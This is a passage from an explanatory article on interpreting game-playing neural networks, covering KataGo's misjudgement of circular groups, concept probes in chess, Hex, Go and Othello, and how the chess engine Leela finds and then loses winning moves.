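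Channel 118 behaved almost the same after Du moved a stone to remove the ladder, so it seems to detect a possible ladder breaker rather than the ladder itself. It also covers only one of the four diagonal directions, and other channels appear to cover the others. Du identified 154 layer-channel combinations that seemed to feed into it, but together they accounted for only about 40% of its effect.

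Du's work explains how Leela Zero gets simple ladders right but doesn't predict which ones it gets wrong, though it could have suggested some. Five layers can carry information across only about ten points of the board, so a breaker further away than that should not show up in channel 118 at this stage. Leela Zero should be less reliable on such ladders unless later layers make up for it.

Du did not study circular groups, but thought it would probably not be hard to get a rough idea of why the attack works. A separate team in a Redwood research programme looked into a problem related to liberty counting but did not get very far. Wu advised anyone trying again to start with eyes. An eye is an empty space inside a group that the opponent cannot safely fill, and a group with two eyes can never be captured. A network therefore only needs to count eyes up to two, which should leave a clearer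 trace in the activations than a liberty count that depends on the surrounding fight.

### Comparing boards with and without a loop

After their attack had succeeded, Wang and colleagues looked inside KataGo using three pairs of the nearly identical boards mentioned earlier, which differ in whether a large loop is complete. They built the first pair by hand, took the second from a game between a team member and KataGo, and based the third on a game played by their trained opponent. In the third pair, the boards differ by one stone moved a single space. The circular group was doomed in the first two pairs and safe in the third.

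The team ran the network on both boards of each pair without any search and compared its activations layer by layer.

They also compared nine versions of the network from successive stages of its training. The version they had attacked was in the middle, and the two newest had begun training on circular groups as part of Wu's repair. On the position from the team member's game, all nine had similar activations up to about layer 11. The newest version's activations then diverged from the attacked version's, clearly from layer 16 and especially from layers 21 and 22. When they averaged the activations within each channel, they found a similar pattern, and both repaired versions diverged from the others after layer 21.

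Wang and colleagues infer that the misjudgement occurs in the later layers. This measurement is weak evidence on its own because it uses a single position. Retraining might have changed how the later layers process all kinds of boards, not only those with loops.

Individual channels in layer 26 give better evidence. Two of the layer's 256 channels, labelled M4 and K15, differed over the entire board between the attacked network and the newest one. The same two channels stood out when the team kept the attacked network and broke the loop instead. This happened in all three pairs, though more faintly in the pair where the circular group was safe. So breaking the loop and training on loops changed the same part of the network in a similar way.

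The team then built a control pair from a position whose loop was already broken. Moving a stone there affected neither the loop nor the state of the game, and M4 and K15 showed nothing unusual.

This pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, because the same two channels stand out in every pair with a loop but not in the control.

The two channels may respond to the loop itself or to something that follows from it, such as the network's estimate of who is winning. Breaking a loop changes KataGo's evaluation dramatically, so any channel that tracks the evaluation would also change, across the whole board. This would fit the fainter signal in the pair where the group was safe anyway, and the team's observation that the sign of the difference depends on whose turn it is. The control pair cannot separate these possibilities, because the stone that moved there affected neither the loop nor who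 was winning. A better test would be a pair of boards without any loop, in which one stone decides whether a large group lives. If M4 and K15 stood out there as well, they would not be specific to loops.

The comparison also doesn't show that the channels cause the mistake. Activations diverge before layer 26, and Wang and colleagues write that the two channels may be where the problem is most visible rather than its root. Testing this would require copying M4 and K15 from the board with the broken loop into the run on the board with the intact loop, as Du did with channel 118, and checking whether KataGo's evaluation recovers.

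The analysis only partly explains the weakness, and it does so after the weakness was exploited. It narrows the search to a region of the network and suggests where to attempt a repair, but the two channels did not lead the researchers to any other kind of position that KataGo misjudges.

### Counting round and round

Wu has proposed a mechanism for the weakness. KataGo was a convolutional network at the time, so each layer updated a point on the board from the 3×3 square around it. Information from further away had to pass from neighbour to neighbour through successive layers. To evaluate the safety of a long group, the network had to collect information about liberties from along the group's whole length.

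Wu suspects that the network counts a group's liberties by passing partial counts from stone to stone. If a stone receives a count of three from its eastern neighbour and has one liberty of its own, it passes a count of four to the west. Counts travel from west to east in the same way. In a row of three stones with one liberty each, the middle stone receives a count of one from each side and adds its own liberty, which gives the correct total of three. The method also works for groups with branches, because every path along the stones comes to an end.

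A ring has no end. Unless the counts carry some record of where they have been, they keep circulating and pick up the same liberties again. As an illustration, suppose that a ring of 24 stones has three liberties in total. After *k* laps the running count is

3 × *k*

so it reads 3 after one lap, 6 after two and 9 after three. A group with three liberties may be in serious danger, while one with nine usually has time to spare. These numbers are invented to show the idea, and nobody has measured such a count in KataGo. But the network is deep enough for it. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked had 40 blocks, and with two convolutions in each, information could travel up to 80 points, or a little over three times round this ring.

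Programmers make a similar mistake when they write code to explore a set of connected places but forget to record which ones it has visited, so the code fails when it reaches a loop. Keeping that record would use more of a neural network's capacity, and self-play did little to train KataGo to do this because, by Wu's estimate, large loops whose safety is in any doubt occur in fewer than one in a thousand natural games. The small ring of stones around a single eye causes no trouble, since a few layers can cover the whole shape and it appears constantly in training.

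KataGo already receives liberty counts as an input, which should have corrected any simple error about the number of empty points next to a group. Wu's view of what networks count could explain why a counting error persists anyway. Strong players care less about the literal number of liberties than about how many moves an opponent would need to capture the group. A group with two liberties may take three moves to capture if the opponent has to make a preparatory move before filling one of them. A network would have to compute this larger number itself, even with liberty counts as an input.

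Double counting may matter even more for eyes, where Wu reports the same misjudgement. If a network counts a single eye twice and has learned that groups with two eyes always live, it would treat the circular group as permanently safe, no matter what surrounds it.

Wu was more than 70% confident that this account is broadly right. RobertJasiek objected in the same thread that nobody had reverse-engineered the network and that the account was all guesswork about a black box. Wu replied that it was definitely not proven.

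### How well the hypothesis holds up

Of the several claims in Wu's account, the best supported is that the loop itself triggers the mistake. Wu edited positions and used KataGo's ownership predictions to see which groups the network predicted would survive. Across many positions, the large error appeared when Wu added the connection that closed a loop, but not after other edits, including ones that surrounded a group without closing the loop around it. The error appeared whether most of the circular group's liberties lay outside the ring or were shared with the stones inside.

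These experiments need only the network's outputs. They answer another forum user's earlier objection that KataGo handles simpler problems involving liberties inside a group, so it must be failing for some other reason. KataGo does handle those problems, as long as no large loop is present.

The Go expert who analysed games for Wang and colleagues found that KataGo also misjudged some groups in which one stone of the loop was missing. A count that travelled strictly from stone to stone would stop at the gap. Perhaps the network, like human players, treats two stones as connected when the opponent cannot realistically separate them. That would be compatible with the hypothesis, but a loop would then be whatever the network treats as connected, which is harder to define in advance.

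Work that Wu did years earlier gives some indirect support to the idea that information spreads step by step along a group. Wu trained small networks with too few layers for information to cross the board. When a large group had two eyes at one end, these networks predicted that the nearby stones would live but became unsure about stones further along the group, which showed how far information about the eyes had travelled. This result shows how such networks handle long groups in general, but not what happens on a ring.

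Wu's repair of KataGo fits the claim that circular groups were too rare in training. Within two months of adding a tiny share of games with such groups, KataGo's evaluations of many of these positions had changed dramatically. But the added training would probably have helped whatever the mechanism was, so the change is weak evidence for or against double counting.

Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and the other engines known to misjudge circular groups were all convolutional, and Wu originally blamed the weakness on how such networks pass information. To test the role of convolution more directly, Tseng and colleagues trained an engine with a vision transformer instead. Each point on the board can then draw on every other point within a single layer, so information does not have to travel around the ring.

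FAR.AI's *Vision transformer* estimates that the new engine was just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits (positions searched) per move. At 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals. The original opponent, trained against KataGo, beat the new engine in only 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training against the new engine, the opponent won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing circular groups. Pelrine also beat the engine with a circular attack.

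FAR.AI concludes that convolution is not the root cause, which is fair in that an engine can have the weakness without a convolutional network. Wu had said beforehand that a transformer might or might not have it. But the two kinds of engine may still fail for different reasons. A transformer could learn its own faulty shortcut for judging groups if treating loops correctly hardly ever helped in training. The opponent needed retraining before it could win regularly, so the transformer's fault may be somewhat different. Pelrine's win suggests a shared fault, because the same general plan worked for a person without any retraining.

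The transformer's only loss to a professional was to Ryan Li, who gained an early advantage with a complicated opening pattern called the flying dagger. Earlier engines had misplayed it too. KataGo had learned to handle it from positions that its developers added by hand, but the new engine's training did not include them. The change of design therefore left at least two old weaknesses in place, and the lack of those training positions is the most likely reason for the one in the opening.

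A network design that alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks gave a more encouraging result. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe this design, called ResTNet, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. (This Wu is not KataGo's developer.) They trained two ten-block networks on the same million games between strong human players, one purely convolutional and the other with three transformer blocks among its ten. Each network then played 720 games against the original circular-group opponent, starting from 24 positions that already contained a loop.

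| Measure | Convolutional network | ResTNet |
|---|---|---|
| Games lost to the attack | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Mean squared error in predicting who owns the points on boards with loops | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Ladders judged correctly | 59.15% | 80.01% |

The mixed network lost less often in all 24 starting positions, according to an earlier version of the paper, *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024). Its losses fell from 70% to none in one position, but only from 90% to 50% in another.

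Both networks learned from the same games, so the number of loops in the training data cannot explain the difference between them. This is the best evidence that network design contributes to the weakness. But the mixed network was also a somewhat stronger player overall, which may explain part of the improvement.

These figures do not establish that ResTNet is a successful defence, because nobody in this experiment retrained the opponent against it. The pure transformer also looked almost immune to the original opponent until Tseng and colleagues retrained that opponent. Wu and colleagues say it is uncertain whether ResTNet would withstand other kinds of attack. Both of their networks were far smaller than KataGo's. Every game began with a loop on the board, so the experiment could not measure how easily an opponent would get ResTNet to form one.

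The central claim, that the network adds the same liberties or eyes again on every lap, has the least direct support. Wu mentions that a colleague had done a little unpublished exploration of KataGo's activations, but no one has published a measurement of a running count. To test the claim, researchers could take rings of different lengths with the same number of liberties and train a concept probe to read the network's estimate of their safety at each layer. If double counting causes the error, the estimate should start to go wrong later in the network on longer rings, because a message needs more layers to complete a lap. Blocking the messages at one point of the ring, by patching in activations from a board where the loop is broken there, should also remove the error.

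Wu calls this weakness intuitive in retrospect, and someone might have predicted it before it was exploited. Programmers already knew that convolution passes information only between neighbours and that engines miscounted the liberties of large groups. Someone who combined these facts might have asked what happens when a group forms a ring, and tested it in an afternoon. They would have been reasoning from the network's design and known failures, without needing to read its activations. Instead, people first noticed the misjudged positions, then a trained opponent showed how to exploit them, and the study of activations came last. That study located where the network's treatment of loops becomes visible, but the mechanism remains a plausible hypothesis.

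## Concept probes in chess, Hex and Go

The study of KataGo's activations started from an already public failure. With concept probes, researchers can instead start from a list of concepts that strong players consider, such as king safety in chess or eyes in Go, and check how well a network's activations encode each one. If a concept is missing or distorted, the network may play badly in positions that depend on it, and researchers could check whether it does with a few test games.

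### Fitting and scoring a probe

For a probe, a concept is a function *c*(*s*) that gives a number for every position *s*. The function might return 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise, or it could return a mobility score from a conventional chess engine. It supplies the right answers for the probe, so researchers need to be able to compute it without the network they are studying.

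A linear probe multiplies each activation at one layer by a weight and adds up the results:

*ĉ*(*s*) = *w* · *z*(*s*) + *b*

where *z*(*s*) is the list of activations for the position, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, fitted probes like this to DeepMind's engine. For concepts with a range of values, they chose the weights that minimise

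mean of (*ĉ*(*s*) − *c*(*s*))² + *λ* · Σ|*wᵢ*|

over 100,000 training positions. The first term is the prediction error. The second pushes most of the weights to zero, and *λ* sets how strongly. Each layer they probed has 16,384 activations, and a probe free to use all of them could match its training positions largely by coincidence. A probe also has to be simple because a powerful one could work out the concept for itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

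They scored each probe on 30,000 other positions with

*r*² = 1 − Σ(*c*(*s*) − *ĉ*(*s*))² / Σ(*c*(*s*) − *c̄*)²

where *c̄* is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positions with and without the concept and rescaled the accuracy so that random guessing scores 0.

A high probe score can be misleading, so researchers compare it with the scores of control probes. McGrath and colleagues trained one set of controls on the raw description of the board. If these score just as high, the network's layers have not made the concept any easier to read. The researchers also trained controls to predict random numbers. If these had succeeded, it would have meant that a probe could extract almost anything from so many activations.

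Neither control rules out that a probe tracks something merely correlated with the concept. For example, a probe for king safety might track the number of pawns in front of the king. It would do well on most positions but fail on the few where the king has many pawns in front of it and is unsafe, or has few and is safe. The network's own judgement might or might not depend on the same pawn count. If it does, those positions would be a blind spot.

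### What AlphaZero encodes

McGrath and colleagues took their positions from 100,000 human games. Many of their concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose evaluation combines hand-written scores for features such as material, mobility, king safety and threats. They wrote another 116 concepts themselves, including pins and forks. They fitted a separate probe for each concept at every layer and at many stages of a million-step training run.

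Early in training, the probes could barely predict Stockfish's total score. From 64,000 steps on, *r*² for this score was above 0.75 by the tenth of the network's 20 layers. The probes began to detect many other concepts at around 32,000 steps. They detected the opponent's threats of immediate checkmate more accurately from layer to layer. Their accuracy on Stockfish's general threat score peaked at an early layer and then fell sharply, perhaps because later layers use this information and then discard it, or encode it in a way that a linear probe misses.

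Some concepts never became readable, and a disproportionate number of these concern pawns. McGrath and colleagues suggest that their method may be responsible, rather than a weakness in the model. There are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so a probe that can use only a few activations may miss much of the information about them.

To connect the concepts with the engine's judgement, they also predicted the value network's output *v* from the concept values:

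*v* ≈ tanh(*w* · *c*(*s*) + *b*)

Here *c*(*s*) is a list of several concepts, and tanh maps the total to a value between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). Material began to matter at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000. When the list contained only piece counts, the weights settled close to the piece values that beginners learn.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, described similar stages after looking at 100 games from each pairing of successive versions. The version from 16,000 steps misjudged material in complicated positions, and the one from 32,000 tended to underestimate its opponent's attacks. Kramnik gave this assessment before seeing the other results, so the agreement is some evidence that concept weights could reveal a half-trained engine's weaknesses. It is weaker evidence about the finished engine, which had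 learned all of these concepts and whose remaining weaknesses are probably narrower.

The researchers also examined the worst 0.05% of the probe's errors in predicting Stockfish's total score, about 15 positions out of 30,000. In 12 of these, the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and White could capture Black's queen. McGrath and colleagues call this a "difference of opinion", not a flaw. Stockfish's formula can leave out a capture in progress because its search plays exchanges out to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account.

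The procedure found no weakness here, but it might elsewhere. It picks out positions where a network's activations disagree most with an independent evaluation, and in this case a person could recognise what those positions had in common. The researchers found this pattern with the first combination of concept, layer and training stage they tried. Looking for blind spots would require a better evaluation than Stockfish's formula, though, because the formula will be wrong in most of its disagreements with a superhuman engine.

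### Whether the network uses the concept

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to build a chain between their own two edges of the board. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied an AlphaZero-style engine on a 9×9 board and paired every probe with a behavioural test. Among the reviewed studies that probed for concepts from human play, theirs comes closest to testing whether an engine uses the concepts it encodes.

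They chose nine concepts from guides for human players. Seven are patterns that help a player connect or block. The simplest is the bridge, in which two of a player's pieces share two empty cells. If the opponent fills one, the player connects through the other. The other two concern cells not worth filling. A dead cell cannot affect the result, no matter who fills it, and a captured cell effectively belongs to one player already.

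For each concept, the team generated 2,500 boards, with and without the pattern. As a control, they moved every cell to a fixed random place on the board. This preserves the information but destroys the patterns, so they counted only the accuracy a probe gained over its scrambled version. For the behavioural tests, they built 100 boards per concept. For the seven useful patterns, the engine could win only by responding correctly to a forcing move. For dead and captured cells, it had to finish the game without filling them.

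By the end of training, the engine could use all seven useful patterns to win. It encoded dead and captured cells less well and filled such cells in 25% of the tests, so weak encoding coincided with faulty behaviour. The study took about 24 GPU-hours, compared with the thousands of GPU-days used to attack KataGo.

But an opponent gains nothing from these moves. The engine learned only to win, not to win quickly, so when nearly every move wins, it often picks a pointless one. In one position, it took longer than necessary to win in 49 of 100 continuations. Weak probe scores were also a false alarm for two patterns involving ladders, which Hex has too. The engine used both patterns correctly, but their probes scored little better than the scrambled control, probably because the patterns always lie along an edge and are easy to detect even when scrambled.

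The engine also had weaknesses that the concepts in the study don't explain. Playing first, it won 92% of its games against MoHex, a strong Hex program. The first player can always win with perfect play, so the engine made a serious mistake in every game it lost. Lovering and colleagues note that they did not test whether a mistake in recognising a concept causes a mistake in using it.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* tests this connection more directly with two chess attacks, one guided by the network's outputs and the other by a board probe. The table gives the share of games in which each attack got the network to make an illegal move, for three networks trained on random legal games to predict the next move.

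| How the attacker chose moves | 500,000 training games | 2 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the network's outputs | 99.6% | 99.9% | 97.2% |
| At random | 95.4% | 85.4% | 67.3% |
| From the probe's errors | 88.6% | 77.9% | 54.1% |

In all 12 networks trained on random games, an attacker who used the probe did worse than one who chose moves at random, despite having full access to the activations. The paper concludes that in most of its networks, the board read by the probe plays no causal role in choosing the next move. These probes read only the last layer, so an internal board at an earlier layer could still matter.

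Researchers can also skip the probe and measure which concepts a network's moves favour. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) does this for Leela, an open-source chess engine. It calculates how much each legal move would change a Stockfish concept, then averages these changes over the moves each layer prefers.

### Rare positions and average scores

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, used 30 common Go terms as their concepts. They collected about 10,000 games with comments by volunteer reviewers and trained probes to predict, from a network's activations for a position, whether the comment on that position contained each term. They studied two networks, ELF OpenGo and one trained to imitate human games.

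They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random position whose comment contains the term higher than one whose comment doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. For ELF OpenGo, "pincer", a way of attacking a stone near a corner, scored 0.91, "eye" 0.73 and "cut" 0.65. Go terms generally scored higher than the control words, and higher than they did with an untrained network, though the control word "opponents" scored 0.89. Reviewers also leave obvious things unmentioned, so a modest score for "eye" is weak evidence of how well the network recognises eyes.

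The team therefore also wrote rules to detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls on the board itself. Probes for these patterns averaged 0.98 in ELF OpenGo. Yet ELF OpenGo misjudges circular groups, perhaps because it miscounts their eyes. The high average doesn't rule this out, because recognising an eye is easier than counting the eyes of a large group, and ordinary games contain very few circular groups that could lower the average.

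The arithmetic of such averages is unforgiving. Suppose that a probe is right on 99% of ordinary positions and always wrong on a class that makes up 0.1% of all positions. Its overall accuracy is

0.999 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0 ≈ 0.989

or 98.9%, compared with 99% if the class caused no trouble. Nobody would notice the difference.

Reading through the errors works better. In a test set of 30,000 positions, this probe would make about 300 ordinary errors and 30 on the rare class, so one error in eleven would have the same cause. But this works only if the test set includes the rare class. KataGo's developer estimates that fewer than one natural game in a thousand contains a large loop whose safety is in doubt. If such a loop is on the board for a tenth of the game, 30,000 random positions would include at most about three with one.

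Probes are most useful on positions that researchers have deliberately made unusual. If a probe is normally right 99% of the time, it would get three or more out of ten positions wrong by chance in only about one in 9,000 sets of ten. Ten well-chosen positions could therefore show that a concept breaks down, but thinking of the right ones is hard.

### Probing on unusual positions

Changing the game slightly is one way to get many unusual positions at once. Chess960 has the same rules as chess but shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, used it to examine a network that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search. They trained probes for six concepts on standard positions and tested them on 240 expert-labelled Chess960 positions.

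All the probes did worse on Chess960. For one type of probe, accuracy on knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away) fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. The paper's summary gives the drop as 10–20%, but its detailed results show drops of about 1.5 to 12 percentage points.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. It could instead encode the concept equally well in Chess960 along a different direction, which a probe fitted to standard chess would miss. Probes trained only on Chess960 often did no better, though they had far fewer positions to learn from. Researchers already knew that this network plays Chess960 at closer to amateur level, so the probes offer at most an after-the-fact explanation of that weakness. But accuracy fell much more for knight outposts than for control of the centre, which suggests that the network should play especially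 badly in Chess960 positions that depend on outposts. If a test confirmed this, the probes would have produced a derived prediction.

In *From States to Dynamics* (November 2026), Cao, Hindupur and Ba look for broken rules rather than weak concepts. They studied OthelloGPT, a small language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves in random games, without seeing a board. They replaced single moves in these games with illegal ones and tested whether the activations revealed the substitution. A linear probe trained on labelled examples separated legal from illegal moves well, scoring 0.94 on the same scale that Tomlin and colleagues used.

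That probe needs someone to label the violations first. For an unknown blind spot nobody can, so the team's other detector is more relevant here. It uses no labels and measures how far the activations move from one turn to the next:

*d*ₜ = ‖*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁‖

After an illegal move, these steps tend to be shorter than usual for that stage of the game. The detector compares the four steps starting at the suspect move with the four before it, so it can flag the move only after the game has continued. It scored 0.68.

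Sparse autoencoders helped somewhat. Cao and colleagues tried eight designs that rewrite the model's 512 activations as 8,192 features, and measured the steps between features instead. The best design raised the score to about 0.75. Training an autoencoder took 8 to 16 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, while fitting a probe took minutes. Earlier results with autoencoders on this model were mixed. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Huben and others, who found only 9 of 180 board-state features, according to its title.

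A detector with a score of 0.68 raises many false alarms. At the threshold the team chose for the original activations, it caught 66% of illegal moves and wrongly flagged 32% of legal ones. OthelloGPT made an illegal move in 11.5% of the games it generated. If the detector worked equally well on these mistakes, then in 1,000 games of about 50 scored moves each, it would catch at most about 76 of them and raise nearly 16,000 false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the mistakes. A few lines of code can check whether any move is legal, so the method would be worth using only where no such check exists.

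### Concepts that nobody listed

None of these studies predicted a weakness that an opponent could exploit, and most could test only concepts that someone had listed in advance. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for chess concepts without such a list, because they wanted to teach people something new.

They started from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. In each, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected, and looked for the direction *v* with the smallest weights such that

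*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations along the chosen and rejected lines. The direction then represents something that the chosen line has more of. They reversed the inequality to find things that AlphaZero was avoiding.

This produced many directions that applied to only one position or represented concepts people already knew. To filter them, the team trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and checked whether it then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in new examples. This test eliminated 97.6% of the directions. The team also dropped 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games could reproduce them about as well as activations from AlphaZero's games.

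Four leading grandmasters, including Kramnik, then attempted puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose by between 6 and 42 percentage points, but each player had few puzzles. Three had 12 in each round and improved from 0 to 5, from 4 to 7 and from 3 to 5 correct. The fourth had 16 and went from 6 to 7. The second set may have been easier, and practice alone may have raised the scores.

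The method finds concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. Schut and colleagues distinguish these from concepts that people have and the machine lacks, the category that includes a blind spot like KataGo's. Swapping the two sides would not be enough to find that second kind, because the method treats AlphaZero's choice as correct both when it extracts a concept and when it marks the grandmasters' answers. If AlphaZero confidently chose a losing line, the method would extract a direction for the mistake and might then teach it. Finding what an engine lacks requires a check that is more reliable than the engine in the positions concerned, such as an exact solver for a small board or games played out against a strong attacker.

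A probe also cannot find a concept in a network that lacks it. If the engine's activations do not distinguish a safe circular group from a doomed one, no direction will separate them. Researchers could take the direction from another network that judges such groups correctly, and test whether the engine's activations can reproduce it. Or they could train the engine briefly on examples of a human concept and see whether its play improves unusually fast. The repair of KataGo suggests that such training could work, but KataGo's developer already knew which examples to add.

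Software may be able to suggest candidate concepts. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, use language models to find properties that appear after one move but not after another, and keep those that also apply to new positions. The method works for chess, Go, draughts and shogi. Researchers could run it on games that an engine lost, then probe the engine for the resulting properties. Because this would still start from observed failures, it could produce a derived prediction at most.

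## Tracing how a chess network chooses, and loses, the right move

Concept probes show what a network's activations contain, but not how the network uses them to choose a move. A network could work out the winning move in its middle layers and still play a different one. Researchers have found thousands of positions where this seems to happen in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela), which is a different program from the Go engine Leela Zero.

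### Looking ahead without a search

Leela, like KataGo, combines a network with a tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela's policy network without the search to find out whether it had learned to look ahead. The network alone has a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a transformer with 15 layers that keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. It scores a move from the final activations on the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. The researchers guessed that the network would also store information about later moves on the squares those moves involve.

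The researchers began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and the best line of play for both sides. They removed puzzles that a smaller version of Leela could solve, since these may not require looking ahead, and those that Leela itself got wrong. About 22,500 remained. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate.

For activation patching, the team made a slightly altered copy of each board, for instance with one piece moved. They picked changes that strongly affected Leela's choice but had little effect on the smaller network's, so that simple rules of thumb would mostly miss the difference. Then they copied activations from the altered board into the run on the original, one square and one layer at a time.

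In layer 10, patching the square where the player's follow-up move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the right move, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by 1.88 on average, enough to bring a probability of 50% down to 13%. Excluding that square, the altered square, and the landing square of the immediate move, the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

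One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the follow-up move's landing square back to the immediate move's landing square, where the final scoring can use it. Each attention head has one weight per ordered pair of squares, or about 1.5 million weights across the network. Zeroing this head's weight for that one pair lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights had a much smaller effect. Jenner and colleagues also trained a concept probe that predicted the follow-up move with 92% accuracy.

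Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, followed the best line further. Cruz often found clear traces of the fifth move, counting both players' moves, and the seventh seemed to be near the network's limit. When Cruz changed squares that mattered to one promising line, the network often switched to another, which suggests that it considers more than one.

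The mechanism depended heavily on the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the follow-up landed on a different square. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. Puzzle types where patching has only small effects might be a good place to look for weaknesses, but small effects can also mean that the information takes a route that patching misses.

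Both studies mainly explain how Leela gets puzzles right. Jenner and colleagues left out its failures because a failed puzzle has many wrong lines, and it was unclear which to look for.

### A move choice at every layer

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* looks for the correct line in the network's failures, mainly with the logit lens. To read layer 8, for example, the researchers switch off everything the later layers would add and pass the result to the policy head, which gives a probability for every legal move. They keep the later layers' rescaling steps because the network rescales its activations after every addition, and the policy head was trained on rescaled activations.

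To test whether these readings were meaningful, the researchers had them play chess against each other. The reading taken before the first layer had a rating of 351. The rating was 993 at layer 5, 1,082 at layer 10 and 1,670 at layer 13, the second-to-last layer. The full network was rated 2,268. So each reading works as a chess policy, though often a weak one.

Until about layer 12, the move ranking read from a layer has almost no relation to the final ranking. In one puzzle that Leela solves, the top-ranked move changes from a queen move to a capture, then to a check that loses the queen, then to a quiet rook move. The winning knight sacrifice does not settle in first place until the last two layers.

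A forgotten puzzle is one that an earlier layer solves but the final output gets wrong. The researchers applied the filters from the look-ahead study and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solves. For the forgotten puzzles, they also required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the right first move has been played. This excludes puzzles where the network cannot find the continuation.

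These two totals don't give a failure rate, because the filters remove easy puzzles and puzzles that no layer solves. On an unfiltered set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, the full network solves 88.6%. The paper's other figures imply that roughly 450 of the failures are forgotten puzzles and 690 are puzzles that no layer solved.

In the unfiltered set, 57% of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of solved ones. In the filtered set, the right move is usually a check or a capture, but in 68.3% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. The right line ends in checkmate in 45.6% of the filtered puzzles.

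The percentages imply that, among puzzles that at least one layer solves, Leela forgets about 10% of those with a sacrifice and 3% of the others. It is more than three times as likely to go wrong when the solution gives up material, but it still usually gets these puzzles right. Sacrifices as a whole are therefore not a blind spot in the sense of a class of positions where the network fails consistently. A narrower description might pick out the puzzles it gets wrong, but the tendency is visible without one.

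### One puzzle from input to output

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two moves, starting with a queen capture on f1 that gives check but allows the white king to take the queen. According to Stockfish, every other legal move leaves Black at least four pawns behind. The table shows the probability of this capture and of three other queen moves at several points in the network.

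| Reading taken after | Captures on f1 (wins) | Captures on h2 | Retreats to c8 | Retreats to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 5 | 66.5% | 23.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 10 | 59.3% | 25.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| Final layer | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

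Before the first layer, the most probable move is a rook move to d2, at 41%. The winning capture ranks first after layer 0, but this is little evidence that the network distinguishes good captures from bad ones at that point, because early layers favour captures in general. The queen's four possible captures together get 98% of the probability after layer 0, even though three of them lose the queen.

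Layer 12 provides better evidence. The winning capture rises to 88% while the other three together fall below 6%, so by this layer the activations distinguish a capture that forces mate from captures that lose the queen for nothing. Layer 12 also contains the attention head that carries information back from the follow-up move. When the researchers set that one attention weight to zero, the final probability of the winning move fell from 5.8% to 1.0%.

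Layer 13 still ranks the winning move first, but gives it a probability of only 31%. The last layer then shifts most of the probability to safe retreats, all of which lose and none of which had reached 1% by layer 12.

### Whether the look-ahead had failed

The queen's captures in layer 0 suggest a general problem with the idea of a forgotten solution. Early layers favour captures and checks, and in the filtered set 77.9% of the right moves are captures and 76.9% are checks. With 15 readings before the final one in each puzzle, some layer is bound to favour the right move in a fair number of puzzles without the network having solved them.

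*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports that in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution is still the top move after the last layer's attention step, until the small network that completes the layer replaces it. A lucky guess in an early layer would not usually stay on top that long.

The researchers also repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. As in solved puzzles, patching showed that the follow-up move's landing square was important in the middle layers. Zeroing the single attention weight in layer 12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Part of this gap is probably because the forgotten puzzles are harder, since probes on a network with random weights also did worse on them.

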